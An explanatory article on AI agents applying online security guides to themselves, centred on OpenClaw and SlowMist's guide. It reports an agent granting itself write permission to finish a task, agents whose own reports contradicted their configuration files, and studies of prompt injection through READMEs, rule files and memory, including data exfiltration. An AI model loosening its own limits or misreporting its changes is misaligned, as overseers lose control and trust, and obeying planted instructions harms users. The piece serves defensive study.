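# AI agents that set up their own security from online instructions: the risks, and what provenance checks can do

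## What does it mean for an agent to set up its own security from a web page?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or access to files. People use agents to install and configure software, often by giving the agent a document from the web, such as a setup guide, a policy template or a list of rules. Sometimes that software is the agent itself. In that case, the document specifies what the agent may read, change and run, and when it has to stop and ask. The agent then applies those limits on its own machine.

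A careful guide may well leave an inexperienced user better protected than they would be alone. But the guide may contain a mistake, the copy on the user's screen may differ from the one the author published, or the model may misread it. Most published research concerns agents that install software, so claims about security settings are often inferred from that research.

### The agent, the harness and containment

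By itself, a language model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, passes it the user's request, runs the tool calls in its reply, feeds back the results and repeats. The harness also decides which calls need a person's approval first. Li (2026) describes this loop for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. User requests, web pages, documents, screenshots and the agent's own stored notes all go into one core, which chooses an action and carries it out through plugins, the browser or the operating system. Li calls these inputs "mixed-trust". The user's words and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which is which.

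OpenClaw is the main example below because so many people run it and give it so much access. A Singapore government case study, IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), describes it as an autonomous assistant that people talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, its GitHub code repository had about 388,000 stars (public bookmarks), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

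Containment means the enforced limits on what an agent can read, change, run and contact. If the operating system denies the agent's account access to a folder, the agent cannot open it, whatever the model concludes. A written rule that the folder is off limits works only if the model follows it. A good model may do so nearly every time, but nothing stops the agent from opening the folder when the model doesn't. Security guides for agents tend to mix enforced limits with written rules, so an agent that reports "guide applied" may have put either in place.

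### How instruction files reach the model

An instruction file is a text file that agents read for directions. These files differ in when their text enters the model's context and in who chose to put it there.

- A README is the front page of a software project, and its authors write it mainly for people. An agent opens it when a user asks it to install or work on the project.
- AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GitHub Copilot's instructions file hold a project's directions for agents. Coding tools load them at the start of a session and keep them as standing context, as Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues explain in *Agent READMEs* (2025). The user may never look at them.
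- A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Its main file is SKILL.md. The programmer Simon Willison, in *16 posts tagged “skills”*, quotes the directions that OpenAI's coding agent Codex receives: the model judges from a short description whether a skill applies, and only then opens the full file.
- A user can also drop any document into the chat, and an agent can fetch one from a web address, once or on a schedule.

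These routes overlap, because an agent can copy a paragraph from a web page into a file that its harness will consult in later sessions. OpenClaw's security policy treats the agent's memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone able to edit them has already got past the operator's defences. A stranger's sentence that the agent saves there is therefore trusted as much as one the operator wrote.

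In indirect prompt injection, attackers place instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a simple case. A user asks for research, one of the web results contains instructions in the page's underlying code, and the agent runs commands or publishes secrets without anyone checking. A security guide is a harder case because the user has asked the agent to follow the page, so an agent that carries out a harmful instruction in it has not obviously departed from its task.

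Typosquatting means publishing something harmful under a name that people or agents easily mistake for a trusted one. OpenClaw made this easier by changing its name twice within months, from ClawdBot to Moltbot to OpenClaw, and ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026) records impersonation campaigns involving the name Moltbot. The proposed remedy for both copies and impostors is provenance, which is evidence of who published a file, from what source, and whether it has changed since. Signatures and digests (short fingerprints computed from a file) supply part of that evidence.

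### SlowMist's guide, step by step

SlowMist, a security company that works mainly on blockchains, has written a guide for the agent itself to read. The original of the SlowMist Security Team's *openclaw-security-practice-guide* (2026) is in the company's own GitHub account. SlowMist has pinned it to the account's front page, and it has about 2,900 stars.

1. The user downloads the guide in the version that fits their release of OpenClaw. Version 2.7 covers releases up to 2026.3, and a beta of version 2.8 covers later ones.
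2. The user drops the file into the chat.
3. The user asks the agent to read it and to name any risks, or any conflicts with the present setup.
4. The user tells the agent to deploy. Under version 2.8 the agent takes in the guide, hardens the system, checks its own permissions, schedules a nightly audit, sets up a backup if the user wants one, and reports.
5. If they like, the user then stages a mock attack to see whether the agent stops.

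The assessment in the third step is the only review before anything changes, and the same model that does the assessment will make the changes. SlowMist's suggested wording for the assessment covers risks and conflicts, but not whether the file is the one SlowMist published.

The Chinese text of version 2.7 gives more detail on what the agent sets up. The user huamu668 reposted it as *OpenClaw Security Guide* on ClawHub, a registry (a server from which people download software packages or skills) for OpenClaw. Following this text, the agent writes two lists of actions into AGENTS.md. It must stop and ask a human before taking red-line actions, such as destructive deletion or sending credentials to an outside address. It may take yellow-line actions, such as changing firewall rules, if it logs them. The agent also narrows the permissions on its configuration files, records a digest of the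 main one, and runs a nightly audit that reports thirteen measures, including healthy ones.

The lists are written rules, while the file permissions are real limits, but mostly on other accounts. The guide is written for an agent running as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. According to its section on known limitations, the permissions do not stop a process under the same account from reading the files, and a full fix needs a separate user account and isolated processes. One of the red lines also forbids the agent to blindly follow package-installation instructions in outside documents. The guide is itself an outside document, and following it is consistent with the spirit of that rule only because the user vouches for it.

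SlowMist works this way mainly for convenience. It wants "zero-friction operations" and holds that "humans shouldn't have to manually execute security deployments". The other reason is that, after trying to package the same protections as a skill, SlowMist found it "far more fascinating" to put the whole manual into the agent's context as what it calls a Mental Seal. In its view, a skill remains an external tool, while the seal reshapes the agent's basic judgement. SlowMist calls the project an experiment and advises people whose machines are not critical to have fun with it.

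The method depends on the agent judging whether a command crosses a red line, and SlowMist's disclaimer lists ways this can fail. A weak model may block safe commands or allow dangerous ones. It may read a rule so literally that it misses another command with the same effect, or so broadly that ordinary work stops. It may lock the wrong file and leave the system unusable. A malicious skill could also use prompt injection to tamper with the guide's text, convincing the agent that the red lines have changed. For a model that cannot manage the task, SlowMist warns of results "worse than having no security policy at all" and recommends a single system-level protection, with humans inspecting skills. The nightly audit adds another risk, since an attacker who altered its script would have a backdoor that runs as root every night.

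Some of the advice conflicts with these warnings. The authors wrote the guide for a single-user Linux server and state that any other environment needs its own risk assessment. Yet they advise Mac and Windows users to give the guide to the agent, let it work out the differences, and then decide whether to deploy the result.

### A second guide, and the copies

*openclaw-security* (2026), a guide from another security company, Knownsec, works partly in the same way. The user pastes a practices document into the OpenClaw dialogue so that the assistant will follow it from then on. Much of the rest is manual: the user has to run an audit script, check which network ports are open, and review skills before installation. The guide contradicts SlowMist's on the most basic setting. It tells users not to run OpenClaw from a root or administrator account and to prefer an isolated machine, whereas SlowMist's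 guide assumes root access and aims at maximum capability.

Both positions are defensible for some users, but someone who searches for a guide and gives the agent the first result may never learn that there was a choice. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' notice *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* (a checklist of OpenClaw security risks) instructs readers never to run the agent as root, but lists SlowMist's repository among its references without mentioning the conflict.

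Other publishers' copies of the guide add a further complication. ClawHub's own scanner rated huamu668's repost "Suspicious", with medium confidence, while the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found it benign. The scanner's warnings were mostly about the guide's content, such as a nightly backup to a remote repository that includes the credentials folder. It also advised readers to confirm that the text came from SlowMist. Another publisher, ara.so, rewrote version 2.8 as a skill called *OpenClaw Security Hardening*. The skill requires a pause for yellow-line actions, where version 2.7 required only a log entry. A user who has only the copy cannot tell whether SlowMist changed that rule in version 2.8 or ara.so changed it in the rewrite.

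The security company Snyk examined a repackaged copy of the guide on 17 May 2026 and failed it. The critical finding in Snyk's *openclaw-security-practice-guide* (2026) rests partly on placeholder addresses in the guide's examples, so the overall rating probably overstates the danger. A finding that Snyk rated only medium matters more, because the copy has the agent download the guide at run time and follow it, so whoever controls the download can directly control the agent's instructions.

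### Readable prose or a fixed script

SlowMist and Knownsec each wrote for one product, but Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, tried to create a general standard for agent-run setup. *The /install.md file* (2026), dated 10 January, proposed that software projects publish a plain-language installation file at a fixed address. It addressed developers' common habit of downloading an installation script, which can be hundreds of lines long, and running it at once without reading it. With install.md, the user would give the agent a page of English describing what should happen, and the agent would work out the commands for that machine. Ryaboy (2026), in *install.md*, announced that the format was already live on every site Mintlify hosts, with the file generated automatically unless a project supplied its own.

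Ryaboy defended the safety of this installation method by arguing that people can read the file beforehand, a harness can ask for approval at each step, and malicious intent is harder to hide in prose than in a script. Ryaboy also acknowledged that, as with any other installation method, users should take such files only from sources they trust.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News were unconvinced. Their thread, reproduced on the site frontpage, is the best record of the dispute. Pete Koomen defended the idea, arguing that a long script is hard to audit, while a paragraph of English makes the programmer's intentions plain at a glance, and that this transparency outweighs the loss of predictability. Others answered that a script at least does the same thing each time, whereas prose leaves room for interpretation, so the result depends on the model and may change when the user switches to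 another. One commenter pointed out that an attacker could inject instructions into the agent anyway, and that malware is more likely to be in the software than in its installer. Another suggested, as a compromise, that the agent turn the prose into a script for the user to read before running it. Someone replied that the publisher could do this once, check the script and post it, but that would just be an installation script again.

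Koomen is right that prose reveals intent better, but it doesn't fully specify the effect, which is what matters for security settings. The thread was about installing software, so this is an inference, but two agents given the same sentence about restricting network access could easily set different limits on two machines. A user who approved the sentence would not have approved either configuration. Having the agent first write out the exact changes for a person to read would solve most of this problem.

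Mintlify dropped install.md on 21 January, within about a week of announcing it, for reasons unrelated to security. Ryaboy explained that few people had adopted it and that skills had more momentum. The replacement, skill.md, covers how to use a product as well as how to install it, and every Mintlify documentation site now serves one. Mintlify's software writes the file and regenerates it whenever the documentation changes, unless the project overrides it. Ryaboy describes a single command that, given only the address of the documentation, finds the skill and installs it into whichever agents are on the machine. According to Mintlify's documentation, agents that connect to a project's server can discover the file without a separate installation. So the text that one user reviewed in March may differ from the text another user's agent receives in April, even if nobody intends harm.

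### Instructions that renew themselves

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went further in January 2026. A user joins by sending their agent a link to a skill file. The agent follows the file's instructions, saving several files locally and adding an entry to its list of periodic tasks. From then on, whenever at least four hours have passed since the last fetch, the agent fetches another file from Moltbook's site and follows its instructions. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reproduced a homepage counter showing 32,912 agents and observed that users have to hope the site's owner never turns on them or gets hacked.

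A user of SlowMist's guide approves one text as it stands at that moment, while a Moltbook user approves a web address and whatever text appears there, now or later. Moltbook's file covered posting and reading, not security settings, but the same arrangement would work for a security policy. It would even look responsible, because people expect security advice to stay current.

### How common the practice is

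Nobody seems to have counted the people who let an agent configure its own security from a web page. The nearest evidence comes from *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 124 users of AI coding environments. Respondents rated their willingness to leave various configuration tasks to an agent from 0 to 10, where 10 meant they had already done so. For setting up a development environment from a README, 80% were highly willing or had done it. The figure was 74% for creating or changing a project's build files and 73% for changing the coding environment's settings. Liu and colleagues recruited through developer communities and academic forums, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, and the percentages combine willingness with experience. Still, coding-environment settings are similar to security settings, so people who let an agent change them probably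 wouldn't refuse on principle to let it configure security too.

Traffic figures from documentation hosts also support this. GitBook (2026) attributed 51.8% of purposeful reads on its sites to AI agents in the week from 27 April to 3 May. On Mintlify's sites, agents' share rose from 15.2% at the start of 2026 to 66% in July, according to Yang's *The state of docs traffic* (2026), and Mintlify counted 78.1% in November. Both companies sell documentation tools for agents, so they benefit from reporting high numbers. Requests are also a weak measure, since an agent can fetch a page without acting on it and may fetch dozens where a person would read one. Despite these limits, the upward trend in agents' share is hard to doubt.

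Instruction files are now common too. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 GitHub repositories where coding agents had worked, and found at least one such file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. The files are mostly about getting work done. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues coded 332 files by hand, 75.9% covered testing and only 14.8% covered security. Shanto and colleagues examined 3,387 files and found a section on security or secrets in 29.9% on average, ranging from 21.5% of Cursor's rule files to 36.3% of AGENTS.md files. Because the two studies used different categories, the gap between them is not good evidence that security coverage doubled in a year, although Shanto and colleagues did record 116 security headings added and 18 deleted.

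Even these figures overstate how often the files cover containment. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues use "security" to mean considerations and good practice for the system under development, such as avoiding vulnerabilities in the code, rather than limits on the agent that writes it. Such limits may appear among the general do-and-don't rules, which Shanto and colleagues found in 81.2% of files on average, but neither study counts them separately. A user who wants an agent to restrict itself will therefore often find nothing about this in the project's own files, and has good reason to look for a guide on the web.

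## How can following a guide leave an agent less contained?

The difference between an enforced limit and a written rule matters most when the model misjudges a request. Hossain and Mahmud (2026) tested that case in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*. They studied Dispach, a harness that gives each agent a tool for changing its own configuration. In an earlier incident, a user had asked an agent to create a file, but the agent lacked permission to write in the user's home directory. It gave itself that permission and wrote the file.

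Hossain and Mahmud wrote eighteen requests for the experiment, each of which allowed the agent to change its settings. Six described a goal that the agent could reach most quickly by loosening one of its limits, such as who may message it or where it may write. Six named the change outright, and six asked for legitimate changes as controls. The agents had either no protection, a written rule, or a check in the configuration tool that refused to change the protected settings. Hossain and Mahmud looked in the configuration file to see whether a change had gone through, because the model's own account was not always true. The table shows how many runs ended with a loosened limit for GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger of the two main models.

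| Protection | Request describes only the goal | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Written rule that names the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Written rule that describes the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Enforced check | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each written rule worked against requests that used its wording but made no clear difference to the others. A rule that combined both wordings still let through 4 of 36. The enforced check let nothing through, although the two models together tried to change a protected setting in 65 of 167 runs. The rates are rough because they rest on six wordings of each kind of request, but the pattern is clear.

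The enforced check sits inside the configuration tool, so an agent with a command line could bypass it by editing the file directly. Hossain and Mahmud say that their guarantee does not cover such an agent. OpenClaw agents usually have a command line. IMDA recommends putting the kill switch, the limits on outbound connections and the logging in a separate layer that the agent cannot change, because it says an agent that can disable these controls "is not contained".

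### Why a security guide differs from other documents

A harmful line in a README leads to an action that the agent's existing limits may still block, whereas a security guide can change the limits themselves. The argument that this makes a guide riskier has four premises:

1. The harness decides which actions to allow by consulting the agent's settings and standing rules.
2. An agent that applies a guide rewrites some of those settings and rules.
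3. The new versions stay in force after the agent has finished with the guide.
4. Users and agents are likely to miss a change that loosens something.

If all four hold, one bad line can authorise many later actions, and none of them will look like a violation.

Harnesses do consult settings in this way, but not for every limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent can modify itself, its configuration may change between one call and the next, and then the scope that someone approved no longer describes the running agent. Other limits lie outside the configuration. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares where agent products enforce their boundaries. It reports that getting past an operating-system sandbox takes a flaw in the operating system, and that some products fix their boundaries at startup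 so that they cannot change later. A guide that an agent applies from inside such a boundary cannot widen it. SlowMist's guide assumes an agent with full control of an ordinary computer, and someone who runs an agent that way has fewer of these outer limits to rely on.

There is good evidence that agents will rewrite their own limits. Hossain and Mahmud saw this on ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and found that harmful rule files led coding assistants to carry out between 41% and 84% of the planted instructions, in some cases changing how the machine authenticates its users. Those assistants ran on 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Microsoft has patched a GitHub Copilot flaw that let attackers run code on a developer's machine (MITRE, *CVE-2025-53773*).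 The attack worked because Copilot could change project files, including settings, without the user's approval (Wiz, *CVE-2025-53773*). *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal study of prompt injection, concludes more generally that withdrawing a permission does not help while the agent can still write the settings that grant it.

Whether the changes last depends on where the agent stores them. Changes to settings files and instruction files persist across sessions unless somebody reverses them, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* observes that users rarely shrink a boundary once they have expanded it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a 2026 survey, describes a more extreme case in which an attacker who poisons a few training tasks can get a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks on later, harmless tasks. Although a web guide is not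 a training task, both leave behind text that the harness keeps using.

There is least evidence on whether anyone would notice that a guide had left an agent less contained. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) gave ten people without technical training a security skill to apply. Three found its repair guides confusing and did not complete the repairs. People who cannot follow a correct guide are unlikely to spot an error in a faulty one, though Zheng and colleagues did not test that. Reading the agent's report is not a reliable check either, since the agent's reply contradicted the file in one of Hossain and Mahmud's runs.

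So the argument is sound for an agent that can write its own limits and has no firm boundary around it. It is much weaker for an agent in a well-built sandbox, because a bad guide can do damage only there. The argument also applies to good advice, since a line that tightens a setting keeps blocking harmful actions long after the user has forgotten it.

### Access wider than the task needs

The simplest way for a guide to loosen containment is to include more permissions than the agent needs. People wrote overly broad policies long before agents did. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined the access policies that developers had written for about 790 cloud applications. Only 6.6% gave each function its own policy, as recommended, and 23.3% had at least one wildcard permission, which matches a whole group of actions. An agent that copies an overly broad template will grant the same excess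 permissions.

Suppose a gardening club has an agent that emails its members a watering forecast every Monday. The agent needs access to three hosts (a weather service, the club's calendar and a mail service) and one folder, which holds the members' list. The club secretary finds a security template for "a general office assistant" and asks the agent to apply it. The template allows access to twenty hosts and the whole home directory, which contains twelve folders.

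| | Task needs | Template grants | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| Folders | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Folder-to-host routes | 3 | 240 | 237 |

The seventeen extra hosts are a second weather service, four file-sharing sites, five social networks and seven software download sites. The eleven extra folders include family photos, tax records and letters from a doctor. The last row is the number of ways a folder's contents could reach a host. It grows much faster than the other two rows because every folder combines with every host, so a template that looks only moderately permissive in each list can be very permissive overall.

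A reviewer should list what the task needs before opening the template, then remove any permission in the template that isn't on the list. To check the result, the reviewer runs the Monday task with every permission granted, then runs it again once for each permission, with only that one withdrawn. If the correct forecast still goes out, the task did not need that permission. Counting each folder in the home directory separately, there are 32 permissions to test, so the check takes 33 runs.

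*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this procedure for the rule files that coding agents read. A language model lists the permissions that a file calls for, and the system runs the same coding task in a series of sandboxes, each missing one of those permissions. If the finished code passes its tests in any of these sandboxes, the system flags the file. It flagged all 314 harmful rule files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, checking a file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents.

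Shi and colleagues also identify two mistakes people can make when doing this by hand. The first is to withdraw access to the photos folder while a separate grant still covers the whole home directory. This leaves the photos accessible, so the reviewer has to confirm that the access is gone. The second is to take the test of success from the document under review. The test must come from another source, because a guide could define success to include the unwanted step.

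In the gardening example, the agent can use either weather service, so each looks unnecessary when the reviewer withdraws it alone, but the task fails if the reviewer withdraws both. A final run without any of the seemingly unnecessary permissions shows whether the agent can still complete the task. Extending Aletheia's method from coding rules to security guides is a nontrivial inference, because a guide has no single task. The reviewer would have to choose typical tasks, and a permission that the agent needs once a year would look unnecessary.

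### New trusted sources and standing instructions

A guide may tell the agent to accept skills from a registry, messages from a channel or updates from an address. Anything that later arrives by that route gets less scrutiny, including material the guide's author never saw. Hossain and Mahmud point out that if an agent can expand the list of people who may message it, a message it is reading could persuade it to do so.

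Even careful authors extend trust in this way. Zheng and colleagues advise users to install skills only from the official ClawHub store, and to add another publisher's skill to vet the rest. Yet they also cite Koc and colleagues, who ran three scanners over 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner. A registry plus one scanner is better than no check, but it isn't enough to justify trusting everything the registry serves. IMDA's criteria concern the individual skill: whether its code is open to inspection, whether its publisher is known, and whether there is evidence of how the publisher built it.

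Instructions can also outlive their purpose. If a guide lets an agent skip approvals while it installs some software, and the agent saves this in its memory without the time limit, it may still be skipping approvals months later, even if the guide's author meant well. IMDA warns that harmful instructions in memory persist across restarts, and that entries that seem reasonable individually can be harmful in combination. After a compromise, it recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean copy, because a restart would not be enough. Agents on Moltbook fetch their instructions again every few hours, so even a clean copy would soon take in whatever the site was serving.

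In a study cited by Zheng and colleagues, Tan and colleagues tried to plant lasting instructions in agents' workspaces and succeeded in 95.5% of attempts, even against models that had resisted ordinary one-off injections well. They blamed defences that do not track where the text in sensitive configuration files came from. The experiment tested deliberate attacks, so the figure does not measure how often a flawed guide would do lasting harm.

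### Protections that are missing

A guide can include a step that removes a protection, perhaps because the protection interferes with an installation. Users may find it harder to notice when a protection they believe they have isn't working. IMDA warns that a policy such as network isolation may not take effect because of other settings on the system, and recommends negative tests, in which someone asks the agent to do something forbidden and checks that it fails.

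The skill in Zheng and colleagues' study accidentally produced an example of this. With the user's approval, it added 146 lines of rules to the agent's instruction files, including one against running as an administrator. On the Windows machine, the agent was running as an administrator at the time. The skill's remedy was to create a separate, less powerful account, but it classified this step as one the agent must refuse, because switching accounts would have ended the agent's own process. The refusal was sensible and the skill reported it openly, but a user who read only the instruction files would have seen a rule against administrator access while the agent still had that access.

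Negative tests can also mislead. Hossain and Mahmud describe an evaluation of Dispach on six hostile web pages in which no harmful action went through. But the model had never attempted one, so the safeguard had blocked nothing. A useful negative test records both that the agent attempted a harmful action and that something stopped it.

Some security gaps are in the product rather than the guide. In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws that let a repository's configuration make seven coding agents run commands, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's advisory for Codex, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, confirms that the code ran outside the sandbox without an approval prompt. A user who followed a good sandboxing guide exactly could still have had this problem.

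### Advice for another version or system

Honest advice can be wrong for a different version of the software. Zheng and colleagues report that OpenClaw has supported sandboxing since version 2026.1.5, and that from versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1 an agent with no sandbox setting runs commands in a sandbox automatically if the machine has the software for it. A guide written for the newer releases could reasonably leave the setting out, but a reader who followed it exactly on a February release might have no sandbox. The checklist in Zheng and colleagues' skill may be wrong in the opposite direction on a newer release, because it counts a missing sandbox setting as a failure.

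Established hardening guides have the same problem. Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELDS*, worked with the US Defense Information Systems Agency's guides for securing operating systems. The right fix for a rule can vary with the operating system version, and the agency revises its guides every quarter, which can invalidate earlier work. An organisation with dedicated staff can keep up with these changes, but a home user who asked an agent to apply a guide once probably won't.

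### The case for letting the agent do it

Without an agent to apply a guide, many people would do no hardening at all, and OpenClaw's starting point is weak. IMDA calls its default configuration permissive. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, the agent can open any file the installing user can open, including stored credentials. Shan and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues, ran OpenClaw through 47 attack scenarios, and its defences succeeded in 17% of cases on average. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw security reports, puts 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified under access, which includes weak authentication and permissive defaults, and 16.7% under injection. These are shares of reported weaknesses, not of harm, but they suggest that ordinary access mistakes deserve at least as much attention as clever attacks.

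Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations in an internet scan on 31 January 2026. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had found 40,214, of which 63% were vulnerable. For late March, a post on longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070, while *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of more than 500,000. The companies use different methods, and the 500,000 figure is second-hand, so "tens of thousands" is the safer estimate.

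It's less clear that these numbers support agent-led setup. According to Censys, OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote use. If so, an installation became visible to the whole internet only after somebody changed a setting or followed instructions that did. But SecurityScorecard, as reported by Techzine, says that OpenClaw listens on every network interface by default. The two companies may have looked at different versions or installation methods. SecurityScorecard also found that the exposed installations were concentrated at large hosting providers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this suggests that people are reusing insecure deployment patterns at scale. Some of the exposure may therefore come from copying setup instructions, which is the practice meant to fix it.

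SHIELDS offers better evidence for the optimistic view. Hamara and colleagues had agents harden three Linux virtual machines, on which a scanner had found roughly 25, 80 and 250 departures from the official guide. For each departure, one agent proposed a fix and two others reviewed it for quality and safety. If both approved, the first agent applied the fix and the scanner checked the result. If the fix failed, the agent could try again, with a limit of three attempts in total. The best run fixed 73% of the departures. Model size did not predict success, and the largest of the six models did worse on two of the three machines than one almost twenty times smaller.

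That result is useful, since Hamara and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 hours of manual work per server each year. But SHIELDS had safeguards that a user pasting a guide into a chat does not have. The guide came from a known publisher, a separate scanner judged each fix, and a fixed filter kept the agents away from disk partitions and file systems, where a mistake could leave the machine unable to start. The agents were also hardening another machine, so they had no opportunity to loosen their own limits. The study is therefore stronger evidence for agent-led hardening in general than for agents configuring themselves.

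### Has anyone measured containment before and after?

No published experiment appears to have measured what an agent could reach before and after it applied an online security guide. The nearest is Zheng and colleagues' evaluation of their skill, Aegis4All, which users can download from ClawHub. The skill adds written rules, audits the installation and guides the user through repairs. Its 20 audit checks cover areas such as account privileges, network exposure, stored credentials and who may message the agent. The score starts at 100 and drops by 7, 4 or 3 points for each failed check, depending on severity, and by half as much for a warning.

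Zheng and colleagues first tried the skill on two machines. The Linux score rose from 58 to 76 after repairs to logging and to the rules on direct and group messages, and the Windows score rose from 62.5 to 76.5. They then gave the skill to the ten volunteers. All ten ran the scan without help and made at least one repair, and six completed all the repairs. Every score improved, and the average rose from 67.75 to 83.30. The volunteers rated their trust that the reported problems were real at 4.4 out of 5, but their feeling of control over the process at only 3.3.

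These are real improvements in settings that matter, such as who can send the agent instructions. However, the same skill supplied the checklist, helped with the repairs and calculated the score, and nobody attacked the agents before or after the changes. Zheng and colleagues had no comparison group of people who made the changes by hand, and they leave controlled studies to future work. They also tested only their own guide on the current installation, so the study doesn't show what happens when a guide is wrong, out of date or malicious.

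A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could start with identical fresh installations and record which forbidden files and hosts each agent can reach, and which forbidden commands it can run, when asked to try. They could then leave one group at the defaults, have the others apply a sound guide, an outdated one or one with a harmless planted error, and repeat the attempts. Counting attempts separately from successes, as Hossain and Mahmud did, would show whether a limit had blocked the agent or the agent had not tried to cross it.

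## How often do agents obey harmful instructions in README files?

In published tests, agents obeyed harmful instructions planted in the material they read at rates from 0% to 85%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the model, the harness and what the researchers counted as obeying. The highest rates come from models that their makers have since replaced. None of these tests used a security guide, so any conclusion about guides is an inference from tests of software setup.

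### The ReadSecBench experiment

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *You Told Me to Do It*. They collected 500 README files from separate GitHub repositories with at least ten stars each, 100 for each of Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, and filtered the files by length to keep them typical. An annotator then added a harmful instruction to each file, usually to send private data from the user's computer to an outsider. Two more annotators checked whether the addition was plausible for that project. The three mostly agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The resulting dataset, ReadSecBench, contains a clean and an altered version of every file.

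For each experiment, Kao and colleagues tested three random samples of 200 files from the set of 500 and averaged the results. They gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could open files, run commands and use the network. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, which they ran themselves. The attack failed if the agent ignored or refused the instruction, or uploaded a placeholder or the wrong file.

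The highest success rate by this strict standard was 85%, with similar results across programming languages. When Kao and colleagues split the runs by the attacker's goal and the layout of the documents, some combinations succeeded in one run out of seven and others in all seven. With so few runs, six successes out of seven would fit a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%. So the experiment shows that this agent often leaked data when a README contained instructions to do so, but it doesn't give a dependable rate for a typical README. Sonnet 3.7 also dates from February 2025, and several generations of models have followed it.

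Kao and colleagues tested four other models in a simulation: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read 150 of the altered files and could call a set of functions, some of which would have leaked private data in a real system. Calling any of those counted as compliance, and the models complied in 46% to 79% of cases. No data could leave the simulation, so these figures measure attempted leaks. Kao and colleagues advise against comparing them with the 85%.

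Kao and colleagues also ran the attack on three more agent systems, and only the Claude agent completed it. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent now called OpenHands, found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing connections. They call this a gap in capability rather than in security, because the model still tried to follow the harmful instructions. That is a fair description of the model, but the network block was an enforced limit that protected the user when the model's judgement failed.

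In the main experiments, the Claude agent sometimes refused or skipped the planted instruction. Their claim that all four agents parsed the planted instructions and tried to carry them out 100% of the time therefore can't hold for the Claude agent in general.

### Would a reader have noticed?

Kao and colleagues also gave altered README files to 15 people aged 23 to 30 at a European university, with backgrounds in computer science, electrical engineering, information systems and robotics. All had used README files before. Each read three files and pointed out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing.

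No reviewer identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews, reviewers noted nothing abnormal, and in 40% they commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing. In the remaining 6.6%, they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

The researchers left security out of the task because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading and thought a warning would inflate the result. The study is therefore good evidence that casual reading offers little protection, but much weaker evidence about people who are looking for danger. Kao and colleagues leave that test to future work. The sample is also small. Even if 18% of similar readers would have spotted the instruction, about one in twenty groups of 15 would contain none of them.

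Someone vetting a security guide would presumably be more alert than these readers were. But a security guide is full of steps that change accounts, permissions and network access, so a harmful step may stand out less there than in the README of a charting library. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Can software spot the instruction?

Kao and colleagues tested 18 detectors. Twelve were rule-based scanners from LLM Guard, Protect AI's toolkit, mostly at their default settings. The other six were language models, which were prompted to classify each README as safe or unsafe and explain why. The table gives the share of files each detector flagged as unsafe.

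| Detector | Clean files flagged (false alarms) | Altered files flagged (detections) |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% |
| BanCode (scanner) | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (scanner) | 70% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% |
| Eight other scanners | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% |
| GPT o3 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% |
| GPT o3-mini | 0% | 30% |
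| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% |

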